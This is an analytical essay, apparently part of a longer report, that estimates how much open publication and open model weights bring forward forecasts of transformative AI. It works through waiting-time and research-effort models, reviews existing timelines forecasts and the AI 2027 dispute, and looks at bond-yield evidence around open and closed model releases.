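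Limits on publishing research could slow the leading laboratories too, because they read one another's papers. Suppose three laboratories each find ten useful improvements a year, four of which are the same at all three. If they all publish, each ends the year with 22 improvements. If none publishes and nothing leaks, each has only its own ten. If none publishes but half of the others' unique discoveries leak, each has 16. A ban only on releasing model weights would preserve most of this exchange, because laboratories could still publish papers.

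The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Peter Barnett catalogued the techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, has proposed going further. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Restricting this research protects the limit, because more efficient methods achieve more with the same number of operations. If methods became three times as efficient every year, after four years a run at the limit would match a run of 81 × 10²⁴ operations using today's methods, about twice what Epoch AI speculatively estimates OpenAI used for o1.

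MIRI's proposal would therefore restrict research as well as its publication, which should slow frontier progress much more than secrecy does. The restrictions on research would be hard to enforce, since many of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue took little computing power to develop. A rule against publication alone might slow progress less than the example of the three laboratories suggests, because the leading companies already keep much of their best work secret. It would mainly restrict universities, Chinese companies and public projects, and the leading companies could no longer learn from what those groups publish.

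### The case against restriction

Opponents of restriction mostly argue about who should control powerful AI rather than how fast it arrives. The AI Frontiers essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential tools from a few companies. With open weights, a hospital or public agency can inspect a model for hidden faults, adapt it to its own work and keep sensitive data away from the developer. The essay argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Other parts of society can take some of those measures, such as fixing software flaws or controlling the ingredients of dangerous weapons.

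On this view, rules that look neutral favour closed companies. A developer that controls access to its model can comply with licensing and liability laws more easily than one that has released the weights. Exemptions for small models don't solve the problem, because an open project loses the exemption as it approaches the frontier. The author admits that open frontier models may still be too expensive for most developers to train.

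Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, says that DeepMind's restrictions on publishing research would hold back innovation. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she doubts that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold as readily. She is mainly concerned about scientists who use such tools, and a loss to them would not necessarily slow progress on the most advanced general models.

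Part of the AI Frontiers argument is out of date. In August 2025, its author wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Eight months later, Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But keeping weights private did not stop the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They ran on OpenAI's own models, chiefly one that it had never released.

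The essay suggests that governments could require independent tests before release and a written justification for each decision, instead of imposing a ban. Testers would need to be free to report what they find. In October 2026, РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности* relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over what outside evaluators publish, partly to protect trade secrets. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for full independence.

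## How far would openness move a forecast date?

A forecaster who accepts that openness speeds up frontier AI progress still has to decide how many months earlier to set the forecast date. The two calculations below show how the answer depends on the assumptions. Inputs without a named source are illustrative, and so are the resulting waiting times.

### A formula for the waiting time

Suppose that transformative AI requires a certain amount of effective compute, and that the best models are still *D* orders of magnitude short of it. Because effective compute is the product of training compute and software efficiency, their growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows by *c* orders of magnitude a year and software efficiency by *s*, the wait in years is:

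*T* = *D* / (*c* + *s*)

Of the three inputs, *c* has the best evidence behind it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Setting *s* to 0.5 means that software becomes about three times as efficient each year. *D* = 6, a millionfold increase, is a pure assumption. Nobody knows how much effective compute transformative AI would take, or whether more effective compute would be enough. These values give:

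6 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 5.0 years

In that time, training compute would grow about 3,000-fold and software efficiency about 300-fold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for compute if the trend continues until 2030. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly multiplies yearly gains of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10x. At that slightly slower pace, six orders of magnitude would take six years.

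Suppose that openness supplies 20 percent of software progress. Without openness, *s* falls to 0.4 and the wait becomes 6 / 1.1 = 5.5 years. If openness supplies half of software progress, *s* falls to 0.25 without it and the wait becomes 6.3 years. Openness therefore brings the date forward by about five months in the first case and sixteen in the second.

The 20 percent has to be a net figure. Suppose other people published 40 percent of the improvements that a leading laboratory used in a year, but the laboratory would have found half of those itself that year. Openness then contributed a net 20 percent of the improvements.

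Nobody has measured this share, though the MIT study of "secret sauce" by Mertens and colleagues suggests a rough ceiling. They attributed about 70 percent of the frontier gains from better methods to shared progress, and the rest to the developer's own methods. If all of that shared progress came from open publication, ending publication would lower *s* to 0.15 and lengthen the wait to 7.1 years. The true effect should be smaller, since some shared progress came from other sources.

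Losing a 20 percent contribution makes the wait 9 percent longer whatever the distance *D*, which adds about two months for *D* = 2 and nine months for *D* = 10. The wait itself is 1.7 years in the first case and 8.3 years in the second, so uncertainty about the distance matters far more to a forecaster than uncertainty about openness.

### How fast is software progress?

In an Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho collected published estimates whose margins of error run from a factor of 1.1 a year to a factor of 300. His own best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he warned that his answer might change from one day to the next. In orders of magnitude, his guess is 1.0 a year, with a range from 0.3 to 1.7.

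One way to measure the pace of software progress is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it at different dates, and see how quickly the compute they needed fell. There are rarely enough models for this to work well. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, software would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Ho treats that as an obvious outlier.

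The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once, which requires assumptions about how compute, capability and time are related. An earlier study by Ho and his colleagues estimated progress at a factor of 3 a year, but it assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. Ho says a critic has shown that this kind of assumption could seriously bias such studies. Neither approach fully captures gains from post-training, because developers publish so little about the compute it uses.

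Some of the fastest estimates measure catch-up rather than progress at the frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. A weighted average of its results gives 60 times a year, and the median gives 16. The overall guess for the following year was 20, with a range from 2 to 200. Developers who are catching up can distil stronger models, but those at the frontier have none to distil, so using 20 in a formula for frontier progress would probably make the forecast date too early.

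Most other estimates are lower. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimated 6.3 times a year, which made software responsible for 55 percent of progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the efficiency of running models, as opposed to training them, rose about threefold a year. That figure covers only open models, to control for the effects of competition, and excludes the part of the price decline that came from cheaper hardware.

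The table shows what Ho's range would mean for the wait, again with *D* = 6 and *c* = 0.7:

| Software improves each year by a factor of | Wait with openness | Wait without a 20% contribution | Wait without a 50% contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (*s* = 0.3) | 6.0 years | 6.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 3 (*s* = 0.5) | 5.0 years | 5.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 (*s* = 1.0) | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 5.0 years |
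| 50 (*s* = 1.7) | 2.5 years | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |

The wait varies a lot from row to row, but a 20 percent contribution from openness moves the forecast date by between four and a half and six months in every row. Faster software progress makes the contribution larger but leaves less time for it to add up.

Openness would move the forecast date further if compute grew more slowly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, and training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Suppose *c* fell to 0.4 while *s* stayed at 0.5. If openness contributes 20 percent of *s*, the wait would be 6.7 years with openness and 7.5 years without it, or ten months longer.

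### How much lost investment would cancel the gain?

The formula treats an order of magnitude from chips and one from software as equivalent, so it also shows how much openness could reduce investment before it no longer shortened the wait. In the 20 percent case, training compute in a closed world grows 5-fold a year, or by 0.7 orders of magnitude, and software grows by 0.4, for a total of 1.1. In an open world, software grows by 0.5, but if companies expect smaller profits and so increase training compute only 4-fold a year, or by 0.6, the total is again 1.1. The wait is then 5.5 years in both worlds.

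If openness supplied half of software progress, it would still offset the slowdown in compute growth if compute grew only 2.8-fold a year. If software improved 10-fold a year, a 20 percent contribution from openness would offset a drop in annual compute growth from 5-fold to about 3.2-fold.

A drop in the yearly growth of training compute from 5-fold to 4-fold would compound into a large difference in spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, which together account for the fivefold growth in compute. If chips kept improving at the same rate, training costs would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. After five years, the largest training run would cost a third of what it would have cost in the closed world. Capital spending has risen since DeepSeek released R1, with no sign of such a large effect, though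 the rise doesn't rule one out.

A one-time cut would matter much less. If openness made every training budget 20 percent smaller but left its growth unchanged, the frontier would drop by 0.1 orders of magnitude. Growing at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, it would recover in a month.

The break-even point also assumes that better software is equally useful at any scale, which the experiments comparing LSTMs with Transformers call into question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme alternative:

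capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

In this scenario, once algorithms are ahead of compute, a better algorithm adds nothing until someone trains a larger model. More compute helps both directly and by letting developers use the algorithms that needed larger models. Even a small loss of investment would therefore outweigh the benefit of any number of shared ideas.

A milder, more plausible assumption is that half of software progress depends on growing compute and slows in proportion when compute growth slows. Openness would then produce no net speedup if it cut compute growth from 5-fold to about 4.2-fold, a smaller drop than in the previous case.

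### A model of research effort

So far *s* has been a fixed number. Economists usually model discovery as the result of research effort, following Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed an equation in which discoveries can become harder as knowledge accumulates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the equation to AI. Written for software alone, it is:

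d*S*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* *S*^(1 − *β*)

*S* is software efficiency (this time as an ordinary multiple), *R* is research effort, and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.5, twice the effort makes research go only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, then once software is four times as efficient, the same effort produces half the percentage growth.

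Suppose effort grows steadily at a rate *n*, so that *R* = *R*₀e^(*nt*). The solution is then:

*S*^*β* = *S*₀^*β* + (*βδR*₀^*λ* / *λn*) × (e^(*λnt*) − 1)

After enough time, the starting value *S*₀ and the −1 hardly matter, and *S*^*β* is proportional to *R*₀^*λ* e^(*λnt*). Now let openness multiply research effort by *m*, permanently. *R*₀ becomes *mR*₀, which adds a factor of *m*^*λ*:

*m*^*λ* e^(*λnt*) = e^(*λn*(*t* + ln(*m*)/*n*))

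The right-hand side is the original path at a date ln(*m*)/*n* years later. Software with openness is therefore as good as it would otherwise have been ln(*m*)/*n* years later, and this is the most that openness can ever gain:

maximum advance = ln(*m*) / *n*

The constants *λ*, *β* and *δ* have all dropped out. If effort grows by 50 percent a year, it takes 0.45 years to grow by 20 percent. A permanent 20 percent boost from openness gives researchers that growth immediately, so it can't be worth more than those 0.45 years:

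ln(1.2) / ln(1.5) = 0.45 years

With *λ* = 1, the advance grows from 0.16 years after one year to 0.39 years after five. It takes longer to build up when *λ* is smaller.

The forecast date moves less than software progress does, because openness in this example doesn't make any chips available sooner. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, 0.45 years of software progress is 0.225 orders of magnitude. Compute and software together advance 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, so the forecast date moves by 0.225 / 1.2 = 0.19 years, or about two months.

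The next table gives the maximum effect for other values of *m* and other growth rates, with *c* at 0.7 and *s* at 0.5 throughout:

| Yearly growth in research effort | Openness adds 20%: software path | Openness adds 20%: forecast date | Openness doubles effort: software path | Openness doubles effort: forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.82 years | 4 months | 3.1 years | 16 months |
| 50% | 0.45 years | 2 months | 1.7 years | 9 months |
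| 200% (tripling) | 0.17 years | 1 month | 0.63 years | 3 months |

The bottom row may be the most realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They assume that total research effort triples each year. At that rate, a laboratory makes up for the loss of outside help within a couple of months.

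Other evidence points towards fast growth in effort. In this model, the growth rate of software settles at *λ*/*β* times that of research effort, and economists call *λ*/*β* the *return to research*. If effort grew only 50 percent a year while software improved threefold, the return would have to be about 2.8. Most estimates are much lower. The best-measured case is an open-source project, the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test every proposed change. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* compares the number of tests with the resulting gains in playing strength, converted into equivalent computing time. It finds a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 by default.

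These estimates are rough too. Cunningham and colleagues get a return of about 1 for AI by dividing the growth of software by the growth of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods that includes the Stockfish study, warns that this kind of simple division probably overstates the return to research in computer chess by a lot.

Even a 20 percent boost to effort may be too high, because openness mostly contributes people and ideas, while research also needs chips. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, adding 1 percent more researchers raises total effort by 1 percent times the researchers' share of the budget. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If openness amounts to 20 percent more researchers, then *m* is 1.2^(1/3), or about 1.06. With effort growing 50 percent a year, that moves the forecast date by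 less than a month. Openness can move the date further if it also lets laboratories skip experiments that others have already run.

### Why the two calculations disagree

A 20 percent contribution from openness moves the forecast date by about five months under the waiting-time formula, and by two months or less under the research-effort model. In the formula, openness changes the growth rate of software, so if openness ends, software falls a further 0.1 orders of magnitude behind where it would have been each year, or one order of magnitude after ten years.

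In the research-effort model, openness changes the level of effort. When openness ends, progress slows at once, but more of the easier ideas are left to find, so progress gradually recovers to the rate set by the growth of effort. If effort grows 50 percent a year, software ends up about 0.225 orders of magnitude behind where it would have been with continued openness, and stays that far behind.

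The two calculations give similar results at first. With *λ* = 1, a 20 percent boost to effort adds about 0.08 orders of magnitude in the first year, close to the 0.1 in the formula. After five years the total is 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the formula. The choice of calculation therefore makes little difference to a forecast of the next year or two, but it matters a good deal for longer forecasts.

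Which calculation fits better depends on whether openness changes the level of research effort or its growth rate. It changes the level if it gives the field a fixed percentage of extra help or spares laboratories a fixed share of duplicated work. Training more researchers who go on to train others, for instance, could instead make effort grow faster year after year. If effort grows by 60 percent a year with openness and 50 percent without it, software improves about 16 percent faster in the long run, at 0.58 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, and the five-year wait becomes 4.7 years.

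Openness may also produce a few ideas that the leading laboratories would never have found. The research-effort model can't represent these, because it treats all ideas as coming from the same pool. If such ideas arrived regularly, the fixed growth rate in the waiting-time formula would describe their effect better.

### Openness is already in the trend

Researchers measured software progress during years when laboratories published the Transformer, the Chinchilla rule and thousands of other papers, so a trend fitted to those years already includes whatever openness contributed. A forecaster who takes *s* = 0.5 from such a trend and then adds 20 percent for open source counts that contribution twice. The formula would give 6 / (0.7 + 0.6) = 4.6 years instead of 5.0, an error of almost five months.

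The date should move only if openness in the future contributes more or less than it did in the fitted period. Let *p* be the share of past software progress that came from openness, and let *q* be its future contribution relative to the past, so that *q* = 1 means no change and *q* = 0 means that the contribution disappears:

new *s* = *s* × (1 − *p* + *pq*)

With *p* at 20 percent, halving the contribution lowers *s* to 0.45 and lengthens the wait from 5.0 to 5.2 years. Increasing it by half raises *s* to 0.55 and shortens the wait to 4.8 years. Either change moves the forecast date by two or three months. The earlier figure of 5.5 years applies only if the whole contribution vanishes at once, which would take far more than one company closing its models.

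The years a trend covers therefore matter. Ho's earlier estimate of 3x a year used models from 2012 to 2023, when the big laboratories still published much of their important work. A forecaster who applies it to the present might reasonably lower it to account for the secrecy since then. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index covers the period since September 2024. It already reflects the laboratories' secrecy, so a forecaster who extends that trend shouldn't lower it further for the same reason.

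The same applies to compute, which grew fivefold a year in a world with many open models. If openness has held investment back, compute would have grown faster in a closed world. To cancel a 20 percent contribution from openness to software progress, compute would have had to grow 6.3-fold a year, again a difference of 0.1 orders of magnitude.

### When AI does more of the research

AI agents could make outside contributions less important. Suppose laboratories supply 100 units of research effort and outsiders 20, so *m* = 1.2. Agents then multiply the laboratories' effort by five but the outsiders' only by two, because outsiders have fewer chips to run them on. Outsiders then add 40 units to the laboratories' 500, *m* falls to 1.08, and the maximum advance in software falls from 0.45 to 0.19 years.

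If agents also make research effort grow faster, the advance shrinks further. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort tripled every year, the advance in the example would be 0.07 years, or less than a month.

However, AI that does the research could also make a permanent boost save more time. In the research-effort model, the boost saves limited time because effort grows whether or not software improves, and would soon reach the boosted level anyway. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort grows only when software improves. Multiplying effort by *m* then multiplies the speed of progress at every stage by *m*^*λ*. With *m* = 1.2 and *λ* = 1, progress that would have taken twelve months takes ten.

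An early lead would also last once AI does all the research. Software that is one month ahead stays one month ahead, but that month may come to represent a much larger difference in capability. If software improves by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, a month adds 0.1 orders of magnitude. If progress became ten times as fast, a month would add a full order of magnitude, but the forecast date would still move by only one month.

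AI progress speeds up by itself only if each improvement in AI adds more to research than the growing difficulty of research takes away. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for this to happen, each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. In a survey they cite, Anthropic's engineers reported becoming four times as productive, while the company's models gained about 16 points on the index. That works out to 9 percent a point, and they think the fourfold figure is too high, though they also think the effect per point has been increasing.

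Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives more support to the idea of a self-sustaining acceleration, because it finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In Tadepalli's simulations, 49 percent of runs led to such an acceleration. The speed of efficiency progress mattered more than any other input. None of the runs in the slowest fifth led to an acceleration, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments slows research.

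Sharing between laboratories could itself help start such an acceleration. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic:

*ℛ* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Over successive models, a small gain fades if *ℛ* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

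Suppose two laboratories each have an *ℛ* of 0.7, so gains fade when they work alone. If they share their methods and each gets an extra 0.4 from the other's gains, the total for each is 1.1 and gains grow in both. Openness could therefore push a field over the threshold even though no laboratory would cross it alone. This would require leading laboratories to exchange useful methods, which publishing weights alone might not achieve.

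Burtsev simulated an open network of laboratories and a closed one. The first laboratory reached AGI after 9.75 years in the open network and 10.4 years in the closed one, a difference of about eight months. The open network was faster even though Burtsev gave it 20 percent less research effort and a longer delay before improvements fed back into research. The gap was much larger at a later threshold for superintelligence, which took 12.6 years in the open network and 16.5 in the closed one. Burtsev chose all the parameters for illustration, and the open network's advantage follows from his assumption that improvements pass between its laboratories much more easily.

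## What do existing forecasts assume about open models?

Burtsev used a separate parameter for openness, which let him compare an open world with a closed one. Openness gets much less attention in better-known forecasts. A forecaster can leave it out and still get a sensible date for transformative AI, because past trends already include its effects. But the forecaster then can't work out how that date would change if developers shared more or less.

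### Timelines models

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when AI could take over coding, and later research, at the leading AI developer. It starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Its main inputs are the leading developer's computing power and staff, and the post that introduces it doesn't mention open models. If the developer has borrowed useful methods from outsiders, the past trend in task length is steeper than its own work alone would have produced, but the model doesn't account for that help separately.

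The group's previous model mistakenly treated a permanent doubling of research productivity as a permanent doubling of the rate at which software improves. A forecaster who added a boost from open source to that model would have overestimated the boost's effect. The new version allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The two versions differ in the same way as the waiting-time formula and the research-effort model.

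With median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model. The AI Futures Project attributes roughly two of those years to the correction and to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Another year came from projecting slower growth in the leading developer's computing power and staff. In most of the earlier calculations, openness moved the date by a few months, which is small compared with these revisions. Openness would matter more if it changed how much computing power developers buy.

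In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the two inputs that delayed the predicted date most were how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns and how slowly better AI leads to more automation. The other inputs had modest effects.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, does have a setting related to openness. In its standard form, an imaginary planner decides how much the whole economy invests in chips and research, and counts every benefit of that research. Real companies capture only part of the benefit. Users can therefore switch on an "R&D wedge", written *ξ*, which makes the planner underrate research:

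perceived research spending = actual research spending / *ξ*

If *ξ* is 2, the planner expects $10 billion of research to achieve only what $5 billion would, and so invests less.

The wedge represents Arrow's worry that companies won't pay for ideas they can't keep to themselves, but not the benefit of sharing those ideas. GATE has a single level of software efficiency for the whole economy, so every discovery is in effect available to everyone at once, whatever the value of *ξ*. A user can raise *ξ* to see the losses from weaker incentives, but can't model laboratories hiding their methods from one another. GATE leaves different market structures to later work.

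### Surveys

A survey that collects only a date from each expert can't show what they assumed about openness. One respondent may expect open models to stay close to the frontier, while another expects governments to ban them. The same problem affects any median AGI date from the Forecasting Research Institute's panels of experts and experienced forecasters. To measure how openness affects these forecasts, researchers would have to ask each person for two dates, one if the leading developers published their methods and one if they didn't.

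Even then, the answers might be too noisy to reveal a difference of a few months. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for full automation of every occupation. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of that 69-year gap must come from the wording.

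### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that open models would fall much further behind over the next couple of years. He wrote that nearly all frontier algorithmic progress now happened at laboratories, that academia was "surprisingly irrelevant", and that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. Andrew Dickson quotes the prediction in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI* (2025).

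He was largely right about where methods come from. Industry produced 29 of the 36 techniques in Barnett's catalogue, and Gundlach and his colleagues traced most of the gains they identified to Google and DeepMind. FlashAttention and Muon are important exceptions. Both studies leave out whatever the laboratories kept secret, and including it would probably strengthen his case. He was also right about secrecy, at least for the leading American companies.

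But open models clearly haven't fallen further behind in the way Aschenbrenner expected. In his 2025 criticism, Dickson cited an Epoch AI estimate that they trailed by about a year. Epoch AI has since put the average lag at three to four months, but it used different methods for the two estimates, so the gap may not have shrunk that much.

He wrongly assumed that a laboratory could keep others from using a method it discovered. Rivals soon worked out how to build models like o1, and followers could also use distillation and learn from DeepSeek's papers.

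Aschenbrenner could still be partly right about the models companies haven't released. If the reports of much stronger unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are correct, the true gap is larger than the published one, which counts only public releases.

### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, while a Chinese rival tries to keep up. Dickson found the phrase "open source" in it only once, in a remark about activists. He thought a scenario should either include open models or explain why they disappear.

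Dickson was mainly worried about danger. In the scenario, a closed model can plan the creation of *mirror life* in February 2028. These organisms, made from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, could destroy the biosphere. He pointed out that if open models trailed by a year, anyone in the world could have a model with that ability by February 2029. The scenario continues to 2030 but doesn't cover what happens then.

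Kokotajlo replied that a year is already a long time in AI, and that "during the intelligence explosion it is so long that it means irrelevance". He used "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI improves itself at a rapidly increasing pace. He thought a minor laboratory might release an equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model in 2028, but that superintelligent systems would by then be helping governments to find and stop anyone who used it to build a weapon. He said he wasn't confident about this and that his team hadn't discussed it much. They had left the subject out for lack of space, and he encouraged Dickson to write his own scenario.

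Alexander gave a similar explanation in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The scenario assumes that open models stay one to two years behind and that the intelligence explosion also takes one to two years. So when the leading company's AI passes human level, open models are only somewhat better than the best models of early 2025.

Dickson returned to the argument in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026). He wrote that Kokotajlo's answer depended on the United States monitoring most users of open models worldwide by about 2028, which the scenario doesn't mention. He doubted that any country could set up such a system alone, even if it had the technology. He also put the lag at only six to twelve months.

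Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if the intelligence explosion is shorter than open models' lag. His colleague Eli Lifland gives a 30 percent chance that superintelligence will arrive less than a year after AI can do all of a leading developer's coding, and a 60 percent chance that it will take less than three years. That leaves a 70 percent chance that it will take a year or longer, in which case an open model with a one-year lag would reach the coding milestone before superintelligence existed, provided that developers were still releasing weights. With a four-month lag, this would happen in even more cases.

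This makes open models too likely to play a part for a forecast to leave them out. It doesn't show that such a model would be dangerous, since closed models would be more capable and could help with defence. Kokotajlo himself no longer expects one company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in the scenario.

The two men disagreed about the effects of open models, but hardly discussed whether those models would bring the first superintelligence sooner. Other commenters on Dickson's post did discuss this. One expected a well-funded, highly focused team to build superintelligence, but thought that large companies could draw on open work and would have to keep up with advances made elsewhere.

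Another participant thought a single good paper might show how to build a weak form of AGI with 200 billion parameters. They cited DeepScaleR, a small model that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after about $4,500 of extra training. Its developers started from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so the $4,500, like the budgets for Alpaca and Vicuna, leaves out most of the cost. DeepScaleR shows that a reasoning method can spread cheaply once somebody has developed it. A cheap new way to build AGI would be a much larger discovery, and openness would matter far more to a forecast if one existed.

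### First arrival and open availability

Part of the disagreement disappears if forecasters give two dates. One is when the first transformative system exists anywhere, and the other is when anyone can download something comparable:

date of open availability = date of first arrival + lag

Here the lag has to start when the first system exists, even if its developer keeps it secret. The lag is therefore the time the developer keeps the system internal plus the time open developers need to match it after its release.

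Suppose a laboratory builds the first transformative system in January 2030 and releases it immediately, and an open model matches it four months later, in May. Now suppose laboratories share less, and the first system arrives five months later, in June 2030, as in the earlier example where openness supplied 20 percent of software progress. Its developer releases it after eight months of internal use, in February 2031, and an open model again matches it four months after release, in June 2031. Secrecy has delayed the first transformative system by five months and the open model that matches it by thirteen.

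The lag could grow in this way even if public comparisons still showed open models four months behind. Alexander expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use their resources to improve the next one. Open developers can't distil a model they can't access, and they may not know it exists. They could still invent the same methods or hear about them from former employees, so they might do part of their four months of work before the model is released.

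A company that keeps its best model internal also gives up some revenue. It would do so willingly only if using the model for research were worth more than selling access to it, or if the model were too dangerous to sell.

Governments could widen the lag too. Alexander predicted that once AI became good at hacking, companies such as Meta and DeepSeek would face pressure to hold back open models until they could prevent their use for hacking. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. But Moonshot, Meta and Amazon released the weights of strong models later that year, so any pressure hasn't stopped open releases so far. An effective worldwide ban could postpone open availability indefinitely while having much less effect on first arrival.

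### What bond markets may reveal

Investors don't publish forecasts of either date, but their trades may reflect what they expect from AI. The *yield* on a bond is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. In a standard economic model, the yield after inflation depends on how fast people expect their consumption to grow:

real interest rate = *ρ* + *γg*

Here *g* is expected growth in consumption, *ρ* measures impatience, and *γ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that varies from year to year. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. If *γ* is 1, an extra 0.1 percentage points of expected growth raises the rate by 0.1 points. Expecting a catastrophe also raises the rate, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

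The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term US bond yields tended to fall around major AI releases, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren repeated their analysis with a more balanced set of 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He compared yields 15 trading days before and after each release. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the median closed release and rose by about 10 around the median open one. When he pooled the two groups, the net change was close to zero.

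He then used a statistical model that allowed for overlapping releases and for the general trend in yields. These are the changes for 30-year American government bonds:

| Type of bond | Around closed releases | Around open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −13 to −18 basis points | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| Protected against inflation | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

The growth theory applies to yields after inflation, so the second row is the better test. The changes there are smaller, which suggests that part of the movement in ordinary bonds came from changing inflation expectations. The difference between open and closed releases is better established than either change alone. In several of Björkegren's checks, he couldn't clearly distinguish the rise around open releases from the trend.

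Forty-seven releases is a small sample for this kind of study, especially because they came so close together. Each release has a window of 31 trading days, so the windows total 1,457 days, but the whole period had only about 700. The average trading day therefore fell within about two windows, often for releases of different types.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If each of the 24 closed releases had permanently lowered yields by 10 basis points, the total drop would have been 2.4 percentage points, more than half of the roughly 4.25 percent average yield that Björkegren reports. The open releases would have nearly cancelled out that drop. It seems unlikely that investors changed their minds so much, in opposite directions, over models that were technically similar.

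Open models were usually weaker than closed ones, and many came from China, so Björkegren checked whether either difference could explain the pattern. He found no consistent difference when he divided the releases by test score or by distance from the frontier, or when he compared Chinese open models with other open ones.

Several explanations remain. Investors may expect open models to produce more growth than closed ones, or a greater risk of disaster. They may expect many ordinary companies to borrow money to build their own systems on open models, whereas the large technology companies can pay for much of their AI from their own funds. More borrowing would raise yields without any change in expected growth. Or the release dates may have coincided with other economic news. Björkegren controlled for some of that news and the difference remained, but he couldn't rule out this explanation.

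Björkegren didn't find the same split in forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The predicted date for when a developer will announce the first general AI system shifted similarly around open and closed releases. If investors do react differently to open models, they may be thinking about who will use AI and who will pay for it, which the Metaculus question doesn't cover.
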